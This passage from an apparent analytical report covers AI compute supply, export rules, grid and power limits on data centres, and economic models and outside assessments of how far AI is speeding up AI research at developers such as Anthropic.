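Chinese developers have used overseas data centres to run Nvidia chips without importing them, but an American rule that took effect in November threatens this access. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cited unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot, one of these developers, expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely.

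A delay like that would make Moonshot's models less competitive. Suppose each new model is three months behind the frontier at release and falls another day behind every day until the next release. Moonshot would be six months behind on average if it released a model every six months, and nine months behind if it released one a year. The lag with yearly releases would probably be even longer, because having fewer chips would also make each new model weaker.

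If Moonshot is right, even a very capable developer needs a large supply of compute. But the shortage would slow its research and training, whereas the compute-owner argument is mainly about running finished models. Moreover, a government rule caused the shortage, and the owners of the data centres in Southeast Asia lost customers they had been willing to serve. The same rule probably made chips cheaper for American developers, so chips can be much scarcer for one actor than for another at the same time.

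### What keeps owners from redirecting their compute

Most of a large owner's compute is already committed. An owner that wants chips back before a long contract ends has to break the contract or delay delivery, and either could cost it a lot of rent. Developers also spread their new business among several suppliers, so an owner that treats one tenant badly may lose future contracts.

Developers are also trying to become compute owners. Anthropic is arranging data centres outside the big clouds, and The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to put its own "Jalapeño" chips in an SB Energy data centre. These projects reduce a developer's dependence on cloud companies and Nvidia, but not necessarily on TSMC, since few other companies can make advanced AI chips.

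Debt puts even more pressure on owners to rent out their capacity. Oracle has a $300 billion contract with OpenAI, and analysts estimated that it might have to borrow about $25 billion a year for four years to deliver the capacity, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Boom's Second Act*. Oracle's debt was already nearly 4.5 times its shareholders' equity. TeraWulf, the developer of Lake Mariner, one of the sites behind Anthropic's expansion, raised $3.2 billion at 7.75%. It owes about $21 million a month in interest, whether or not the buildings have a tenant. An owner with debts like these cannot pressure a developer by leaving its data centres empty for long.

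Google is in a much stronger position. Its parent company's debt was only about 11.5% of equity. Roughly half of Google's AI compute, or about 2 million H100-equivalents, does not serve cloud customers. Google could move some of those chips from advertising to its AI laboratory without breaking any contract, though its advertising business would suffer. It also has leading models to run on them. Much of its advantage therefore comes from being a developer as well as an owner, which makes it a poor example of how much leverage owning compute gives by itself.

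### How long the advantage could last

Compute is hard to add within a few months, especially in large, connected clusters. During that time, an owner can have considerable leverage over a tenant with no alternative, but only if the owner is free to take the chips back. Most owners with long contracts will not have this freedom, but SpaceX will from early 2027, when it can begin giving notice to Anthropic.

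Over one to three years, tenants can do much more to protect themselves. Lenders will provide about $24 billion for Anthropic's TPU systems by the summer of 2027, and chip shipments should rise sharply that year. The fall in multi-year rents suggests that people signing leases now expect chips to become easier to get. But if demand keeps growing tenfold a year, the new supply will not be enough and owners will be able to raise rents again.

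Many of the long contracts end in the 2030s, and owners will then be much freer to choose how to use their chips. But developers will have had years to build their own data centres, so owners will benefit only if something still limits construction. Heim's argument about countries may be stronger over this period. A government can cut off a foreign developer regardless of what the data centre's owner wants, and a country without advanced chip factories cannot solve the problem by leasing from someone else.

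## Electricity and grid access as the limit on compute

Compute owners keep their advantage only if rivals cannot quickly build more data centres, and electricity is the most commonly cited obstacle to doing so. If power is scarcer than chips, much of the leverage may belong to whoever controls power stations, transmission lines and permission to connect to the grid.

### When power is the binding constraint

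A constraint is *binding* if relaxing it would raise output while relaxing any other would add little. For example, a company with 100,000 chips in a warehouse and no powered building to put them in is limited by power, since more chips wouldn't help it, while a company with a powered building and empty racks is limited by chips.

China seems to have enough electricity for AI but too few chips. Fortune (2025) quoted Rui Ma, an analyst who had toured the country's AI hubs and found that people there considered energy a "solved problem". Chinese companies own few AI chips, and American export rules limit how many more they can buy, so extra power stations would add little to their compute.

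It is harder to tell whether power or chips limit compute in the United States. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg saying the company would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. But chips were also scarce in 2026. Power can be the limit at one site and chips at another, and a company starting a site today has to guess which will be scarcer when the site opens.

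### From gigawatts to copies of a model

OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of power at the end of 2025 came to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Epoch AI made the same conversion for earlier years.

| End of year | OpenAI's capacity | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | 1.1 |

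The last column falls because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year. An owner that cannot get more power can still expand its compute by replacing old chips, but much more slowly than OpenAI has expanded its own.

One gigawatt can run about 900,000 H100-equivalents at 1.1 kilowatts each. Sevilla estimates how many tokens the newest Nvidia chips can produce. Those estimates cover about 8 million H100-equivalents, so they can be scaled down to one gigawatt. The table uses Sevilla's assumption that every chip serves Kimi K2.6, along with a new assumption that each copy of the model writes 100 tokens per second.

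| Typical use | Output from one gigawatt (tokens per second) | Copies running at once |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 2.3 billion | 23 million |
| Coding agents | 680 million | 6.8 million |
| Long coding sessions | 56 million | 560,000 |

A larger model would reduce all three figures. Estimates from the International Energy Agency (IEA) provide a rough check. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) reports the IEA's estimate that the chips use around 1.1 watt-hours for a standard request to an agent and 50 watt-hours for one that involves reasoning. Epoch AI found that the chips take only about 40% of an AI data centre's power, so one gigawatt could handle about 8 million reasoning requests an hour. This matches the bottom row of the table if each request produces about 25,000 tokens.

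Delaying a one-gigawatt site by a year therefore costs its operator a year's work from at least half a million agents, on these assumptions.

### How a data centre gets connected

A site that draws hundreds of megawatts can overload distant power lines. Before connecting one, engineers run an *interconnection study*, which simulates power flow at peak demand and identifies the equipment that would overload. They estimate the cost of upgrading that equipment, and if the customer decides to go ahead, the utility builds the upgrades.

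New power stations go through a similar process in a separate queue. Works in Progress reports that the median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Joining the queue is cheap, so developers submit speculative requests, or request several locations for one project. They eventually withdrew 72% of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force engineers to redo the studies of projects further back, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. One restudy raised a wind farm's bill for upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating.

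Bajarin (2026), in *The Hyperscaler Capacity Partner Hierarchy*, reports from industry conversations that a data centre's grid study takes six to twelve months and a new substation another two to three years, for a total of two and a half to four years. CRA (2025), a consultancy, put the wait for a gas turbine at several years. New gas plants will give grid operators little help soon, since SemiAnalysis forecasts that the United States will add less than 10 GW of gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028.

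### Rules in PJM and Texas

PJM runs the grid that serves nearly a fifth of Americans, in an area from New Jersey to Chicago that includes the data centres of northern Virginia. It expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres responsible for 30 GW of that. PJM holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available in a future year, and the auction for the year from June 2027 ended 6.6 GW short of the capacity PJM considers necessary for reliability (FERC, 2026).

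FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, is still deciding how to treat large customers. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed it to consider new rules for sites above 20 megawatts. FERC asked the public whether customers that agree to cut their use when the grid is strained could have their connection studies finished within 60 days, and whether large customers should pay the full cost of grid upgrades. In June 2026, FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) found that PJM's rules appeared unjust or discriminatory, and told PJM to defend them or explain how it would fix them. The order proposed a higher threshold of 50 megawatts.

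PJM (2026) responded on 16 November with a plan to study power stations and large customers together, which it expects to cut the study time from two years to one. Customers willing to limit their use could get interim service while the utility builds the upgrades. PJM asked FERC to rule within 120 days, by about mid-March 2027. Miller (2026), writing for an association of corporate energy buyers, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the plan would slow connections. Even if PJM is right, a faster study would save at most a year, and customers would still have to wait for the substation.

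In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT faces a much longer queue of connection requests. Walton reported in June that data centres made up almost 90% of it (*Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*, 2026). By August the queue had reached an estimated 474 GW, about five and a half times ERCOT's record demand. Governor Greg Abbott then ordered an audit of every data centre request. ERCOT delayed its first group of studies, known as Batch Zero (Walton, *Texas hits pause on data centers*, 2026), and aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, 2026).

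Developers will never build most of those 474 GW. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026) reports that ERCOT considers its own demand forecasts wrong because it has received so many requests. The size of the queue is therefore poor evidence of how much power AI needs. The queue still delays real projects, because engineers cannot easily tell them from speculative ones.

### Ways round the queue

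The most popular way to avoid waiting for a grid connection is to generate power on site, or *behind the meter*. In 2024, xAI's Memphis data centre could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 GW of firm equipment orders for such projects, about 20 GW of them placed in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each, or over 2.1 GW in total, to power 1.4 GW of computing equipment. The extra capacity is presumably for cooling and to cover for engines that are out of service.

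A data centre can also stay on the grid and promise to use less when demand peaks. Grid operators build for a few extreme hours a year, so much of their equipment sits idle the rest of the time. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an Epoch AI guide, cites an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption at peak times, equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. Batteries could cover some of those hours, but they would run out within a few hours during a long cold spell. Spare generation also can't reach a site if the power lines between them are full.

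Data centres already have backup generators, so many could leave the grid for a day, but a grid operator can rely on this flexibility only if it controls the timing. Data centres that leave without warning can do harm. PJM (2026) reports that on 22 July, nearly 3.9 GW of data centres switched to their own generators at once after a routine transmission disturbance, affecting voltage and frequency across the eastern grid. PJM has proposed rules to keep data centres connected through such disturbances.

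Operators can also move the work to wherever power is available. This is easier for inference than for training, because one customer's request doesn't depend on another's and can run on a few dozen chips. Sending a request 3,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back takes about 30 milliseconds, which is negligible when an agent works for an hour. A developer could keep its experiments in a large cluster in Virginia and serve customers from smaller sites in several other states. Epoch AI has described how a developer could also divide a 10 GW training run among a dozen sites, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

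### Whether buyers can pay their way out

Epoch AI, the best-known sceptic of the power shortage, argued in a December 2025 newsletter titled "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?" that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky gives the main reason, which is that energy costs little compared with hardware, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford to get power for them.

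Power is a small part of the cost of AI capacity. A gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of an on-site power plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt, so paying double for one would add 10% to the total. A gigawatt used all year is 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost $526 million at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. Tripling that price would add about $1 billion a year.

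Delay costs much more. If $35 billion of the $50 billion goes on chips that last five years, leaving them idle for a year wastes $7 billion, more than the entire power plant costs. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that inference can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt per year, enough to repay the plant in about 20 days. That seems too optimistic for a whole company. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $46 billion a year. Dividing that by the 1.4 GW it reportedly had at the end of 2025 gives $33 billion per gigawatt, so repaying the plant would take 55 days of revenue. The true period is longer, because Anthropic had more capacity by the second quarter and other costs to pay, but even a payback of several months would be excellent.

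Money does less to shorten delays in permits and construction. Holbrook and colleagues expect that, of the 75 GW on order, only enough to power about 3 GW of computing equipment will be running by the end of 2026. Getting an air permit can take a year or more even in the fastest states. Permit delays forced Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which will serve OpenAI, to switch to less polluting fuel cells, and the site then had trouble with its gas pipeline. Some buyers are already reselling turbines from failed projects. Stargate, the data centre programme led by OpenAI, planned more than 9 GW by 2029 and had 0.3 GW operating in April 2026.

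The industry has still grown very fast despite these delays. The record capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, and outside forecasts predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. Holbrook and colleagues also reject the widespread claim that half of the American capacity planned for 2026 has been cancelled. They have some incentive to be optimistic, since they sell forecasts of this market and predicted the rise of on-site gas early, but their count includes only binding orders.

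Power shortages therefore seem to limit particular sites, for perhaps one to three years at a time. Bajarin expects the overall shortage to last until at least 2030. Epoch AI could still be right that the industry as a whole will get most of the power it wants, because a company refused in one place can pay more or build elsewhere. Rich companies can do this much more easily. Lenders want a signed customer before they finance an on-site plant, customers want a credible completion date, and the developer needs money for equipment deposits before it can offer that date. Google can pay the deposits itself, but a start-up may never get its plant financed.

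### Local opposition

People who live near data centres complain mainly about pollution and electricity bills. Nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, rose sharply in nearby Memphis neighbourhoods after xAI installed its turbines. The campaign group Food & Water Watch argues that off-grid data centres tend to build dirtier and less efficient gas plants.

The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity bills is mixed. Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor's finding that data centres caused up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in early 2026. But states with many data centres, such as Virginia and Iowa, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. New customers can lower everyone's bills by sharing the cost of existing lines, or raise them if the utility has to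 build new lines.

Opponents can delay a project through permits, courts and local bans. Some places have imposed moratoria on data centres, and a Heatmap headline listed by Faster, Please! reports lawsuits claiming that these are unconstitutional. The energy journalist Sonal Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that the Texas governor's audit covers ownership, finances, water use and community effects, and that projects that refuse to disclose this information could lose grid access.

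Developers can often go elsewhere when they meet opposition, though nobody seems to have a good estimate of the capacity it has delayed. xAI put its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, a few hundred metres from the Mississippi border, and built the power plant on the Mississippi side. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months as "temporary" units without an air permit, then approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant. Opponents are challenging the exemption in federal court. A single town has little leverage over a company that can build elsewhere, but a state as large as Texas has much more.

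### Who gains if power is scarce

If a utility delays a one-gigawatt customer by a year, it might give up $526 million in electricity sales, while the customer loses billions of dollars of income. This imbalance seems to give the utility great power, but it usually cannot charge what a desperate customer would pay. American Affairs explains that state commissions set prices from the utility's average costs, and proposes making data centres bid for access instead. Under present rules, the shortage affects customers mostly through delays.

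Owners of existing power stations can charge more. PJM's customers will pay a record $16.4 billion for generating capacity for the year from June 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pressure Mounts to Fix Key US Grid as Costs Hit New Highs* (2025). Makers of on-site power equipment also gain, but competition among them is increasing. The number with large off-grid orders rose from 12 to 22 in a year.

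Regulators have the clearest power to change a company's conduct, but American law divides that power among several bodies. PJM wanted to cut off large customers first in a shortage unless they brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). It had also denied a complaint from PJM's market monitor, which asked FERC to let PJM hold back large customers until there was enough capacity for them (RTO Insider). A state government can do more, as Abbott showed when he halted the Texas queue, though a long halt would send investment to other states.

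Firms that already hold sites connected to the grid may gain the most over the next few years. Bajarin thinks landlords that supply a powered building and leave the chips to their tenants are in the best position. One of these landlords, Core Scientific, had leased out 1.1 gigawatts by July 2026 and was collecting rent on 437 megawatts of it. Nvidia reportedly leased 704 megawatts from another, Hut 8, which Bajarin interprets as an attempt to reserve scarce power for Nvidia's chips before the hyperscalers fill the sites with their own.

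Scarce electricity makes the big compute owners' running data centres harder to copy, which gives them more leverage over any tenant that needs capacity within months. But developers can also obtain the kinds of sites these owners use. Anthropic's main Texas campus, which Google supports financially, will have more than 1.5 GW of off-grid generation. Once it is running, Anthropic will depend less on cloud providers' grid connections and more on a gas supply and the engines on site.

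## How AI that does AI research could speed up its own progress

A developer waiting for a grid connection can still improve its models through research that gets more out of its existing chips, and AI systems now do a growing share of that research. If better models speed up the work that produces the next ones, progress could accelerate without any new data centres. The forecast that the developer with the fastest self-improvement will gain the advantage depends on this.

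### Degrees of automation

Suppose a research team wants to know whether a new training method makes a model better at mathematics. At the lowest degree of automation, a person plans the experiment, and an AI writes and corrects the code. At the next degree, the person asks for the experiment, and the AI writes the code, runs it, fixes whatever breaks and reports the result. Beyond that, the AI also chooses the direction of research, such as which of 20 possible methods to test with scarce computing time and when to abandon one. The highest degree is full replacement, when AI can do all the work, from the first idea to the finished model, at least as well as the human staff and for the same money.

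Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines *recursive self-improvement* as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point.

Leading developers already use AI for most of their code and for many whole tasks, but choosing a research direction is harder for AI. In April 2026, Anthropic said the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment" (quoted by Kwa, 2026, for the AI testing organisation METR). AI's research judgment may be catching up with its engineering. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic test in which Claude made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Making good individual decisions doesn't prove that a model could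 direct a research programme for months.

### The software feedback loop

*Software* here means everything that determines an AI system's performance except its chips and data, such as the model's design, the training method and the programs that run the model. In the *software feedback loop*, better AI does better AI research, which makes better AI, without more chips. For example, a model might find a way to run itself with half the computation. The same chips could then run twice as many copies, all of which could look for the next improvement.

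In another loop, better models earn more revenue or attract more investment, which the developer spends on chips and data to train still better models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this already happens inside individual companies. This loop is slower than the software loop because new chips and data centres take time to build. A developer relying on the software loop needs no new capacity from chipmakers or compute owners, though it could still lose access to the chips it already rents.

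### The standard model

Economists usually describe the software loop with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. If *A* is the level of software and *R* is the amount of research going into it, then, leaving out a constant,

growth rate of *A* = *A*^(−β) × *R*^λ.

The number β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the amount of research stays the same, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate to 71% of what it was. The number λ measures how much progress speeds up when research increases. It is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the research makes progress only 1.52 times as fast.

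Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good gets twice as much research out of those chips, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if

*r* = λ ÷ β

is greater than 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a doubling of software multiplies the pace by 1.52 because there is more research and by 0.71 because ideas are harder to find. The pace rises by about 7%, so the next doubling takes only 0.93 times as long. With λ = 0.4, it takes 1.07 times as long.

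| *r* | λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.07 | 13.9 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 7.5 years |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 3.6 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as good. When *r* is above 1, the doublings shorten so steadily that the formula predicts infinite progress within a finite time, about 15 years in the third row. That cannot happen, so the formula must stop applying at some point.

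An *r* slightly above 1 would be hard to notice at first. The first three doublings would take 2.8 years with an *r* of 1.2 and 3.2 years with an *r* of 0.8.

Progress could also become very fast with an *r* below 1, because *R* jumps when AI first takes over the research. Suppose a developer with 1,000 human researchers replaces them with AI that does the work of 100,000. With λ = 0.4, progress immediately speeds up 6.3-fold. Each doubling then takes 7% longer than the last, but software would have to improve 100-million-fold before progress slowed to the human researchers' pace. This assumes that the AI researchers have enough compute for their experiments, which they may not.

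### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate *r* from past growth. When software improves at a steady rate, research input must be growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, if software doubled 1.2 times while research input doubled once, *r* was 1.2.

Two 2025 reports from the research organisation Forethought estimated *r*. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson) puts it between 1 and 4. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden) puts it at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists other central estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models.

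Forethought's estimates have at least two weaknesses. Davidson and Houlden's figure comes from computer vision, which may be a poor guide to language models. Both reports also measure the fall in compute needed to *train* a model of a given quality. But the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can support depends on the compute needed to *run* a model, which may fall at a different rate.

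Researchers also disagree about how fast software has improved. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency that range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for all stages of training together. If research input triples each year, the lowest estimate implies an *r* of about 0.4 and the highest about 2.1.

Many past efficiency improvements may not help a developer that can't add chips. Tadepalli cites a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but about 2.6-fold came from changes that help more as models get bigger, so a developer that stopped adding chips might have gained much less from the same ideas. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, however, that researchers may have found so many ideas of this kind because they expected bigger models, and that they would have looked for different ones if they couldn't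 add chips.

Finally, both Forethought reports start from fully automated research. Their values of *r* describe what might happen after AI has fully replaced human researchers, so they are of little use for studying a company where people still do much of the work. Two papers from autumn 2026 cover that case.

### Two loops and a total elasticity

Cunningham and colleagues describe the process using *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. They start with two loops. In the *self-feedback loop*, existing software makes further improvements easier or harder to find. In the *core feedback loop*, better software makes models more capable, and more capable models find more improvements. The strength of the core loop is the product of its two steps, so

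total elasticity = self-feedback + (effect of software on capability × effect of capability on research).

Suppose software becomes 1% better. Through self-feedback, this raises the amount of improvement made each year by 0.5%. It also makes models 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises yearly improvement by another 0.3%. The total elasticity is 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1. Because this is above 1, yearly improvement grows faster than the software itself, and progress accelerates even without more people or chips. If the total were below 1, progress would gradually slow unless the developer added people or chips. The standard model with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 also has a total of 1.1, because its self-feedback is 1 − β = 0.5 and its core loop, the effect through model capability, is λ = 0.6.

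Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how strong the core loop must be for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They calculate that each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude had made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came with those 16 points, productivity rose by about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Reaching the 15% threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

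The fourfold figure is probably too high, since staff estimated it themselves, which strengthens the conclusion that the loop was not yet sustaining itself. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each percentage point to grow as models take on more of the work. The threshold is also uncertain because it assumes that efficiency triples every year. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% average.

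Acceleration could also start and then stop, a pattern that Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose AI can improve a process that accounts for half the cost of training, but not the process that accounts for the other half. Even if AI made the first process free, the total cost would only halve. Some processes also have a limit. For example, a program that already runs at 50% of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues think a growth spurt is most likely where a computer can check the results cheaply.

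### Efficiency and capability when people still do some tasks

Tadepalli divides AI progress into two parts. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Doing an automated task better counts as a gain in efficiency, because Tadepalli treats higher quality and lower compute use as interchangeable within a task.

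A sustained acceleration requires gains in both efficiency and capability. If people still have to do half the tasks, their speed will eventually limit progress, however fast AI does the other half. If AI learns new tasks but becomes no cheaper to run, the developer has to spread the same number of automated researchers over more work.

The model shows how much the two depend on each other. Let *L* be the number of human researchers, *X* the amount of AI labour measured in equivalent researchers, and α the share of tasks AI can do. As long as people do only the tasks AI cannot,

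research capacity = [α^(1/σ) *X*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. When σ is 0, no substitution is possible. The table applies the formula to a developer with 1,000 human researchers, using Tadepalli's main value of 0.61 for σ.

| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
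|---|---|---|
| Equal to 10,000 researchers | 4,300 | 11,000 |
| Equal to 100,000 researchers | 5,500 | 68,000 |

Ten times as much AI labour raises capacity by only about a quarter when AI can do half the tasks. Raising the share of tasks AI can do to 90% without adding AI labour brings capacity to 11,000, the number of people plus the number of AI researchers. Making both changes raises capacity 16-fold.

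A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs two returns above 1, one for efficiency and one for capability. Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The estimate for capability uses METR's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes with 50% success. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. After removing the part of this growth that came from more training compute, Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45.

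Both estimates are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, but that share depends on which inputs count as plausible, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

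The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and including it could make acceleration less likely. The model also assumes that people always keep some tasks, and it gives little weight to the possibility that AI chooses research directions better than any person. Changing these assumptions could make acceleration more likely. In both papers, the conclusion can change with how fast efficiency grows, which developers know much better than outsiders do.

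### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence of how much AI has sped up research at a developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

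METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that newer, unreleased models raised it to 1.9.

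Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

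METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast.

That is a large effect, but it is not yet evidence of a self-sustaining loop, because AI could make research 1.6 times as fast and then help no further. For that, the pace would have to keep rising as the models improved, even if Anthropic stopped adding chips and staff, and it has been adding both. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next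 year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would help settle the efficiency question, and details of possible bottlenecks. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and said a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

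METR's conclusion is still more credible than Anthropic's public account. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from data in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in its amended share prospectus that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

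### How much research Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided its work on models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated each category.

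The estimate covers thinking and planning as well as programming, which makes it more informative than a count of code. But Anthropic published only the overall shares, so nobody outside the company can check the categories or the ratings. A model may also misjudge its own contribution. If the model applied the same standard in February and August, the rapid rise is probably more reliable than the exact level.

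If Claude's 26% of the work took no human time and people did the rest as before, the staff would finish their work 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

### Why the share of code is a poor measure of speed

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This shows very little about how fast the research is going. Suppose a researcher used to write 100 lines of code a day and now writes 50, while an AI writes another 450. The AI's share is 90% and the number of lines has risen fivefold. But if the AI needs three lines where a person would need one, the amount of useful code has only doubled. The researcher also has to think, run experiments and discuss results, and may be no faster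 at any of these.

Kwa tried to work out how much faster researchers had become from Anthropic's report that staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take a share *c* of a researcher's time, code output has risen *M*-fold and other work is no faster, a simple economic model gives

gain in researcher productivity = *M*^*c*.

If researchers produce eight times as much code and spend half their time coding, the gain is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa's best estimate is lower, about 2.5, because AI probably writes longer code than people do and some of it is barely useful, such as code for a chart of project tasks that nobody would have made by hand. Other researchers at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

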